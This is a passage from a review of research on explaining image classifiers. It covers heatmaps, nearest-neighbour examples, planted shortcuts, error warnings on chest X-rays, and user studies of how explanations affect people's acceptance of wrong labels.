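All these guarantees have the form φ(x) ⇒ c(x) = c(v), where c is the label that the classifier gives. The formula does not include the object's true class, so the misclassified images in the table above have sufficient explanations that are as valid as those of the correctly classified ones. For these images, the proof shows that the network was bound to return the wrong label.

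The sign classifier with the white-line shortcut could have a short, readable sufficient explanation. If a white line in a particular place always makes the classifier output "stop", then the condition "there is a white line here" guarantees that decision. The classifier will therefore also misread a give-way sign beside such a line as a stop sign.

To conclude that the object is a stop sign, an engineer must also show that whatever meets φ is a stop sign. This is a claim about roads, so analysing the network's parameters cannot prove it. Labelled photographs could support it if enough of them met φ, but two photographs will hardly ever meet a condition that fixes hundreds of similarities at exact values. Conditions stated as ranges are easier to test. In the penguin network, "royal beak at least 6.7 and everything else at most 3" also guarantees the label, with worst-case scores of 82 to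 81, and someone could collect images that meet this condition and count how many show royal penguins.

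## Using explanations to find flawed models and wrong decisions

Engineers can use explanations for two jobs. Before deployment, explanations may expose a fault in the model or its training data, such as a shortcut, a batch of mislabelled images or a kind of scene that the data hardly cover. In operation, an explanation may warn that a particular decision is wrong, so that a person or another system can step in. For the first job, an explanation only has to point to the right possible fault, because engineers can then test for it. The second job is harder because nobody knows the right label at that moment, so the warning works only if explanations of wrong decisions differ measurably from those of correct ones.

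### Snow, watermarks and scanners

The best-known example of a fault found this way is from 2016, when the developers of LIME explained a classifier that told huskies from wolves. The explanations showed that the network identified wolves by the snow in the background, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recall in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In 2019 another group used relevance propagation on a classifier for horses and cars. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other.

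Such cases are anecdotes that made heatmaps look like good tools for finding shortcuts, but nobody counted how often a heatmap missed a shortcut or marked one that the network ignored. Some shortcuts also have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which a heatmap would have no obvious place to mark. To measure how well explanations work, researchers plant a shortcut and check whether the explanations reveal it.

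### Planting a shortcut

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a simple version of this experiment. It adds a 5-by-5-pixel white square to the top-left corner of every training image of a car, and the network learns to associate the square with cars. On test images with the square, the brightest point fell on the square in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On test images without it, the brightest point was still in that corner in 56% of saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. The textbook concludes that these tools can expose a shortcut, "but only if you know to check".

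Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they don't already know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. They called a network flawed if more than 85% of predictions switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut.

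They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, on which scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of average scores across the three data sets when the shortcut was the tag.

| Maps compared | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on a tagged image, with an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
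| Normal network on a tagged image, with the same ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Flawed network and normal network, on an untagged image | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they marked it almost as strongly when the network ignored it (second row). For dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). An engineer who sees a bright tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed that the flawed network relied on the blur.

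The third row represents an engineer who has never seen a tagged image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the flaw in this case, and this is clearest for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the maps of the flawed and clean networks were only weakly similar. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown shortcut, and judges them by how far the explanations of flawed and clean networks diverge. However, an engineer with a single network has no clean version to compare it with, and two clean networks may also produce different maps.

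The same study tested training images as explanations, ranked by influence functions. When the test image contained the shortcut, images with the shortcut made up a larger share of the top-ranked training images for the flawed network. This held for all three shortcuts, including the blur that the heatmaps had failed to expose. However, the study measured this using the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class. A higher share looks like a good result, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that it could give false confidence in a flawed network. When the test images did not contain the shortcut, the measure did not distinguish flawed networks from normal ones.

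### Two hundred people look for the flaw

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group was told about possible shortcuts and the other was not. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training images or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. These were the median answers:

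| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Flawed network, not told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who had not been told about shortcuts did not reject the flawed network, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Those who had been told rejected it only with TCAV, which requires someone to name the suspected concept in advance. Heatmaps lowered the median rating for the flawed network from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a manager would be unlikely to stop a deployment over it. With influential training images, the median was 3 in every condition. These images seem to have made people more cautious about all networks without helping them tell a flawed one from a normal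 one.

### A watermark that the network ignores

The false alarms in that study suggest another reading of the horse and the watermark. Perhaps the heatmap marked the watermark because it was conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful shortcut.
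- In the second, half the photographs in each class had it, so it said nothing about the label.
- In the third, no photograph had it.

The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

Clark and colleagues then measured how strongly five heatmap methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was close to 2 when a test image had the watermark and close to 1 when it did not, regardless of the network's training data. Across all networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending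 on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or noise in training explained 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

An edge detector gave similar results. Clark and colleagues also reversed how brightness was encoded, so that dark pixels had high values. The images were unchanged, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than before. This fits the earlier finding that a heatmap that multiplies a derivative by the pixel's value partly reproduces the photograph.

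The study used the absolute values of the maps, which discards the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it, and it did not test Grad-CAM. Despite these limits, it undermines the usual practice of inferring from a heatmap that a model relies on a shortcut. A highlighted watermark is at most a reason to test this directly, by adding the watermark to other photographs and seeing whether the model's labels for them change.

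### Searching a whole data set

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, and it depends on somebody noticing the pattern. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues criticise most such analyses for working image by image and assuming that a person can see the shortcut. They instead compare heatmaps from the network under test with heatmaps from a network trained to predict the suspected attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that averaging over a data set assumes the shortcut is always in the same place, and groups images with similar patterns instead. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into segments, such as sky or road, and lists the average heat in each. The paper reports that this exposes shortcuts even when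 they occur in only a small fraction of images.

Heatmaps can also point to gaps in the training data. In *Unpacking “Baby”*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) group images of one class by their embeddings and arrange images from two groups in a two-by-two mosaic. They run the network on the mosaic, make a Grad-CAM map for the class, and calculate what share of the heat falls on each group. If one group receives 30% of the heat on average over 25 mosaics, its "dominance" over the other is 0.3. Groups with low dominance tended to have far fewer matching images in the training set. An engineer could use this to decide which images to collect next.

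Showing training images is a more direct way to find faults in the data than marking salient features, because the viewer sees the faulty images themselves. Nearest neighbours revealed the near-duplicate frames in the drone experiment, and they can also reveal wrong labels. They are weaker at revealing shortcuts because the viewer has to guess which feature the images share. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tries to fix this by combining both kinds of explanation. Its method finds the training image that did the most harm to a prediction, then marks the responsible pixels in that image. If a patch planted on training photographs of dogs makes the network mistake a patched ship for a dog, the method should highlight the patch in the training image.

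### Can a heatmap warn of a wrong diagnosis?

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, is the most thorough test of heatmaps as warnings in operation. They trained two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital in California, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each of up to 12 findings per X-ray, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

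A network flags a finding as present when its output for that finding exceeds a threshold. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a good warning of errors would have been useful. The heatmaps did not locate findings well. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area outlined by radiologists 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time. DenseNet's rate ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH to 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi.

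In operation, nobody has drawn an outline, so Chapagai and colleagues needed a measure of plausibility that works without one. A separate program finds the lungs and heart in each X-ray and draws a region R around them. The measure, *anatomical enrichment*, is

E = (share of the heat that falls inside R) / (share of the image that R covers)

E is 1.5 if the region covers 60% of the X-ray and contains 90% of the heat, and 1 if the heat is spread evenly over the whole X-ray. Dividing by the region's share of the X-ray matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, so the region covers more of some X-rays than others.

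Before the analysis, they set out three hypotheses:

- **H1:** For the same finding, heatmaps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital than at the training hospital.
- **H2:** Wrong flags have less concentrated heatmaps than correct ones.
- **H3:** Adding enrichment to the network's confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

The first hypothesis held only for DenseNet, and only within individual findings. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A change in the heatmaps may therefore show that the images come from a different hospital, but not that the decisions have become worse.

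To test the other two hypotheses, they used the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct decision above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Their measure of confidence was the margin, the distance between the network's output and the threshold. For H3 they combined the margin with a check of whether the network gave a similar output for the mirror image of the X-ray. They fitted this combination on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without. The results for flagged findings were:

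| Network and site | AUROC of enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | +0.0022 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | −0.0087 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.0233 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | +0.0002 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | +0.0048 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | +0.0017 |

The margin alone scored between 0.61 and 0.69, modest but better than enrichment in every case. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, adding enrichment could have raised the score by no more than 0.011 for either network at any site, so H3 failed. H2 held clearly only for DenseNet in Hanoi, the case in which adding enrichment lowered the score most.

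### Why the warning reversed

At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the combination fitted there used high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, high enrichment was a sign that a flag was correct, so the combination ranked errors worse than confidence alone did. LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, showed a similar change between the two sites, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

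Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose that flags for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.8 and flags for a nodule always have 1.4. At one hospital, 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the nodule flags are correct, so high enrichment goes with errors. At another, 60% of the heart flags and 30% of the nodule flags are correct, so high enrichment goes with correct decisions. Within either finding, enrichment is constant and can't separate correct flags from wrong ones. The real data are roughly similar. Within single findings, DenseNet's enrichment had a median AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance.

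Refitting the combination with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction of the rule but did not significantly improve the detection of wrong flags. It did help detect findings that the network had missed, raising the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet. A missed finding often leaves a concentrated patch of evidence that is too weak to reach the threshold. These gains required labels from each hospital, and Chapagai and colleagues think the labels would be better used to adjust the thresholds. With thresholds set at the NIH, DenseNet detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema) there but only 0.8% at Stanford.

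In practice, confidence was more useful than enrichment for choosing which flags to keep. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

Enrichment is a crude summary of a heatmap, which limits what the study can rule out. The region includes the whole chest, so a map that marks the wrong lung scores as high as one that marks the right spot. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, so a score below 1 could identify few of the wrong flags. A finer measure might do better, but computing it would require knowing where the finding should be, which in operation is part of what the network is supposed to determine. Chapagai and colleagues also did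 not test whether radiologists can get more from the maps than a formula can.

### Agreement among neighbours across layers

Explanations by similar examples are easier to turn into warnings, because a program can count the labels of the neighbouring examples. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) count them at every layer. They reason that the network represents a misclassified image first like its true class and later like the wrong one, so the labels of its neighbours should change from layer to layer.

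For an image x and a candidate label j, their program finds the k nearest training images at each layer and counts the ones with a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ (number of neighbours at the layer whose label is not j)

The sum runs over all layers. The program then compares this count with the counts for a set of labelled calibration images, each measured against its true label:

pⱼ(x) = share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j)

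The method returns the label with the largest p, and this value is the prediction's *credibility*. Suppose the program looks up 75 neighbours at each of a network's four layers, and 60 of the 300 neighbours for the junction photograph are not stop signs. If 85 of 850 calibration images had 60 or more neighbours with a different label from their own, the credibility of "stop" is 10%, so the label has unusually weak support in the training data.

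Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and 43 classes of traffic sign. It hardly affected accuracy, which rose from 93.4% to 93.6% on the signs. On distorted images or images from classes outside the training data, average credibility fell below 10%, while the ordinary network's confidence was still 20% to 50%. This is good evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence about ordinary errors, where the image is familiar and the label is wrong. On normal test images, the network's confidence tracked its accuracy more closely than credibility did, though nearly all the confidence values were above 0.8.

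### Distances to training images and to rival classes

A simpler warning uses only the distance to the nearest training images, on the assumption that a classifier is less reliable far from anything it has seen. The *trust score* of Jiang and colleagues also takes the classes into account:

trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

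Before computing the trust score, the method can discard outliers from each class. A score below 1 means the image is closer to another class than to the one the network chose. In the earlier toy example, the network labelled a photograph "give way", although the nearest stop sign was at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 and the nearest give-way sign at 3.16. The trust score is 1.41 / 3.16, or about 0.45, which is a clear warning that the label may be wrong.

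Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score beat the classifier's own confidence on data with few features. For images it offered little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. They prove that when the score is high, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the data, which can itself be wrong about an ambiguous image.

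The newest results mostly favour confidence too. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared warning scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 changed conditions, including blur, noise, drawings and photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. Confidence here means the highest softmax probability. The average AUROCs for three networks were:

| Warning score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
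|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Trust score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Confidence combined with a distance (CANARY) | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Distance alone was no better than chance on the first network. The trust score did much better because it compares classes, but it still did worse than confidence on all three networks. Shin and Kim explain that training already arranges the embeddings so that the last layer can separate the classes. A distance that measures the same separation therefore mostly duplicates the information in the confidence.

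Their own method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the training embeddings vary most and measures distance in the remaining directions, using only training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with confidence, which gets between 70% and 95% of the weight. On their main measure of how well a score ranks errors, the combined score did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests across five networks. The neighbours therefore add some information, but they raise the AUROC in the table by less than 0.01. The neighbours in the remaining directions may also differ from the images that an explanation would show.

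In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found that adding a distance can make a warning worse. On CIFAR-10, confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.822 for the distance to the average embedding of the predicted class. A score fitted to confidence and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes) reached 0.924, and adding the distance lowered it to 0.881. This is weak evidence about neighbours in general, because the experiment used one network and one training run, did not test changed conditions, and measured distance to a class average rather than to actual neighbours. The result is consistent with wider evidence, however, since *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting errors.

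Neither Shin and Kim nor Gogulapati tested the agreement of neighbours across layers, so it is still unclear how it compares with confidence as a warning of ordinary errors in current networks. The drone's split votes were often wrong, but this does not settle the question, because a warning is useful only if it adds information beyond the network's own low confidence.

### The missing comparison

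Almost nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same faults. Adebayo and colleagues came closest for shortcuts, but they ranked training images by influence rather than similarity. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would spot a hospital tag sooner by looking at nearest neighbours than by looking at a heatmap.

The evidence on detecting wrong decisions comes from separate experiments. Chapagai and colleagues did not test neighbours, and Shin and Kim did not test heatmaps. Their AUROCs can't be compared directly, because detecting a wrong flag on a chest X-ray is a different task from detecting a mislabelled photograph. A fair test would apply heatmap-based and neighbour-based warnings to the same network and the same errors, with the network's confidence as the baseline, and then repeat the comparison at a new site without refitting.

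### Why errors come with plausible explanations

Both kinds of explanation use the numbers that produced the decision, so they tend to reproduce its mistakes. A network flags a nodule with high confidence when it finds strong evidence for one. Chapagai and colleagues point out that this evidence is in the chest whether or not there is a nodule. DenseNet's class activation map only breaks the class score down by location, so when the network is confident but wrong, the map shows where the misleading evidence was.

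Neighbours reflect the network's mistakes in a similar way. When the network places an image among the wrong class, the image's neighbours come from that class, as in the drone's unanimous errors. Shin and Kim accept that CANARY cannot detect such errors, where the image is typical of the wrong class in every respect that the embedding records.

Suppose the toy network gives a red shop board the embedding (6, 8), the same as training image A, a real stop sign. The network labels the board "stop" with 92% confidence. Its nearest neighbour is a stop sign at distance zero, and its trust score is infinite. A real stop sign with the same embedding would get the same label, neighbours and scores, so no warning computed from the embedding alone can distinguish the two. A method that also uses earlier layers might distinguish them if the difference between the board and the sign is still present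 there.

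## How each kind of explanation affects people's judgement

A person reviewing a classifier's decision can notice things that the embedding leaves out. For example, anyone who looks at the photograph of the red shop board can see that the board belongs to a shop. An explanation helps the reviewer if it makes errors caused by these omissions easier to notice without casting doubt on correct decisions.

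### Accepting, rejecting and trusting

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a classifier's decision when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the usual experiment, participants see an image, the classifier's label and sometimes an explanation, then say whether the label is correct. Researchers measure the share of correct labels that participants accept and the share of wrong labels that they reject. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it depends heavily on how many wrong labels the experimenter includes.

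Participants may also accept a correct label because they recognised the object themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, an October 2026 review, therefore recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often clinicians changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI result, as well as how often they corrected a wrong one.

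In other experiments, participants predict the classifier's output, which tests whether they understand the classifier. Many experiments collect only ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heatmaps on a five-point scale against statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification," which people can agree with even when the classification is wrong.

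These measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 labels, 900 right and 100 wrong, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 800 of 900 | 880 of 900 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All labels accepted | 840 | 950 |
| Operator's accuracy | 86% | 91% |
| Rated trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

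With explanations, the operator trusts the classifier more and is more accurate, because most labels are correct and the operator rejects fewer of the correct ones. But the operator also accepts 70 wrong labels instead of 40. If a wrong label can make a car drive past a stop sign, the explanations have made the system less safe, though they would look like a success in a study that reported only trust and accuracy.

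### Heatmaps against nearest neighbours

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They asked 320 lay people to judge a ResNet's labels for either ImageNet photographs or photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one of the following:

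- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks the small set of pixels that gives the class the most confidence
- a map from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier
- the three nearest training images from the predicted class

A third of the labels were right and a third were ordinary errors. The rest were errors that the researchers had caused by altering the image almost invisibly. The groups' average accuracy was:

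| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps. Grad-CAM did no better than the map that ignored the classifier, so its information about the network apparently didn't help these viewers. Heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong, and people can find the main object in a photograph unaided. Neighbours gave people training images to check the label against. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the training images showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph did not have.

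When people judged dog breed labels, seeing either neighbours or extremal perturbation maps made them significantly worse than seeing confidence alone. Most lay people can't tell similar breeds apart, so they accepted wrong labels when the three dogs shown as neighbours looked about right. The harm from neighbours came from the altered images. For unaltered photographs, Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy at the data set's natural mix of easy and hard cases. People shown neighbours reached 82.88%, slightly better than the 81.14% from automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold. The other groups did worse than the automatic rule.

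The percentages in the table also reflect an unusually high share of wrong labels. Two thirds were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dogs.

Neighbours also did better than Grad-CAM in a smaller experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers, by 76.67% to 68.00%. However, each group had only five or six people, who were chosen for their familiarity with the method they used. The study also found a correlation of at most 0.22 between how well a heatmap located the object and people's accuracy, so a developer can't assume that the heatmap with the best localisation score is the most useful.

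Asking users which kind of explanation they prefer may not reveal which one helps them judge more accurately. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants often found feature-based explanations easier to use but were more accurate with examples.

### Showing the rival classes

Showing people neighbours from only the predicted class can mislead them, because it leaves out the images most likely to show that the label is wrong. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports a study in which 709 lay participants judged labels for everyday photographs or for images of 200 bird species. Half of the labels were wrong. Participants rejected 41.22% of the wrong bird labels when they saw no explanation, but only 33.22% when they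 saw up to five neighbours from the predicted species.

A third design chose neighbours by matching patches between images, and marked the five pairs of patches behind each match. People who saw these explanations rejected 53.45% of the wrong bird labels but accepted fewer of the right ones, 85.99% compared with 89.87% without an explanation.

Each of these groups judged a different classifier, so some of the difference may come from the images they saw. The effect of the marks is clearer, because another group saw the same neighbours without them. Accuracy on birds was 69.72% with the marks and 65.72% without. On everyday photographs, the marks made no significant difference. People who saw no explanation were the most accurate there, at 81.56%, compared with 75.76% for those who saw ordinary neighbours. This conflicts with the 2021 result for ImageNet, perhaps because the groups in the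 later study judged different images from one another.

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) varied the classes that the neighbours came from. Sixty lay people each judged 30 bird labels, about half of them wrong. For each label, 33 participants saw the five nearest training images from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one image from each of the classifier's five most probable species.

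| | Five images of the predicted species | One image of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The people who saw only the predicted species accepted about 84% of all labels, and their accuracy was barely better than the 50% they would have got by accepting every one.

Showing examples from several classes helps people because an image's resemblance to one class supports that label only if the image resembles the other classes less. Suppose the classifier labels a tern "Caspian tern" and shows five Caspian terns. All five look like the bird in the photograph, so a person who doesn't know that several other terns look similar will accept the label. With one image of each likely species, the same person can look for the best match. The trust score relies on a similar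 comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a second network to compare the example images with the photograph, and it raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%, which shows that the images contain usable evidence.

Whether contrasting examples would improve overall accuracy in practice is another matter, because the classifier would be wrong much less often than in the experiment. If 88.59% of the labels were right and people accepted and rejected at the same rates as before, the results per 1,000 birds would be roughly these:

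| | Five images of the predicted species | One image of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 832 | 763 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |

With the contrasting examples, people would let through about a third fewer errors but make more mistakes overall, because they would raise more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a drone that can hover while someone checks again, but they are more of a problem for a car that brakes in traffic.

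Contrasting examples may also be less popular. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to rate explanations of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit. People found explanations less convincing and trusted the system less when they saw the most similar case with the opposite outcome alongside the most similar case, rather than the most similar case alone. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, so lower trust was arguably justified. The study did not use images or test whether people could spot the wrong predictions. Still, a developer who chose explanations by their ratings might well discard the kind that helped people catch more errors in the bird experiment.

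### Predicting a baseball classifier

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether seeing a picture's nearest neighbours helps people predict a classifier's output. The classifier decided whether a picture was about baseball. Each of 149 people predicted its answer for 60 pictures, in three blocks of 20, and learned the actual answer after each picture. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, while the control group did not.

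The classifier was right on 14 pictures in each block. A participant who recognised every picture and always assumed that the classifier was right would therefore score 14. The average scores were:

| | Control group | Group with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First block, no neighbours | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

Neighbours significantly improved people's predictions, but only to about the level of that simple strategy. They helped most when their class matched the classifier's answer, and tended to mislead people when it did not. They were also only a rough guide to the classifier's decision, because the classifier used all 4,096 of a picture's features, while the program that chose the neighbours compressed those features to two dimensions and picked the closest pictures on the resulting map.

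The neighbours also made people less accurate at judging the pictures themselves. Participants had to say whether each picture was really about baseball, and the control group was right about 98% of the time throughout. The group shown neighbours was right 98.9% of the time before seeing any, but 92.4% and 93.4% in the two blocks with them. For one picture, only 56% of this group gave the right answer, against 99% of the control group. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect would probably be weaker with ordinary pictures. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses a human reviewer as an independent check, because the explanation can lead the reviewer to make the same mistake as the classifier.

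### Errors that seem more correct

People are expert at reading handwritten digits, so they should be hard to mislead about them. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which a total of 349 people rated whether a network had labelled digits correctly, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Some saw the three nearest training images as an explanation, and others saw three unrelated digits.

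The explanations made no reliable difference to ratings of correct labels. They raised the average rating of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. In one example, the network classified a 6 as a 0, and the explanation showed training zeros that looked like sixes, which made the mistake easier to understand. The effect was small, and people still generally recognised the errors. In all the errors, the digit resembled the wrong label.

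People's overall trust in the system depended on how often they saw it fail, and explanations had no significant effect on it. In the first experiment, different groups saw error rates of 3%, 30% and 60%, and trust was clearly lower at 30% than at 3%. But people who saw more errors also rated each error as more correct. The average rating was 1.23 at a 3% error rate and 1.99 at 60%.

Kenny and colleagues tested whether marking the relevant features makes a difference when people are shown a similar example. They showed 163 people 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs and eight correctly classified ones. Every photograph came with a similar training image, and for half of the errors a box marked the matching region in both images. They split the errors into two sets of 12, so that each error appeared with boxes for some people and without them for others.

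In one set, the boxes raised the rating of ambiguous errors from 2.83 to 3.04, but they had no such effect in the other. This is weak evidence, because Kenny and colleagues separated out the ambiguous errors only after seeing the results, and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036).

They consider the higher rating appropriate. One photograph shows a pie decorated with lemons, which the network called "lemon", and the box shows that the network's label was based on the fruit. That is a reasonable defence for a photo library, where either label may do, but not for a safety function that depends on the label "pie". In the 2022 bird experiment, marked patches had the opposite effect and helped people reject errors. Those explanations marked five pairs of patches instead of one, and some of the patches were in the background, which may have alerted people to a poor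 match.

### Clinicians and heatmaps

Most of the evidence from professionals comes from medicine. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians, and the review rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

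Of 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no difference, and one had mixed results. In one study that found harm, ten clinicians accepted the AI's output 86% of the time, even on cases where it had deliberately been made wrong.

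Heatmaps added little in the better studies:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. The last gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were wrong.
- Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.
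- Forty-five emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM maps on real patients' chest X-rays, and did not change their diagnoses.

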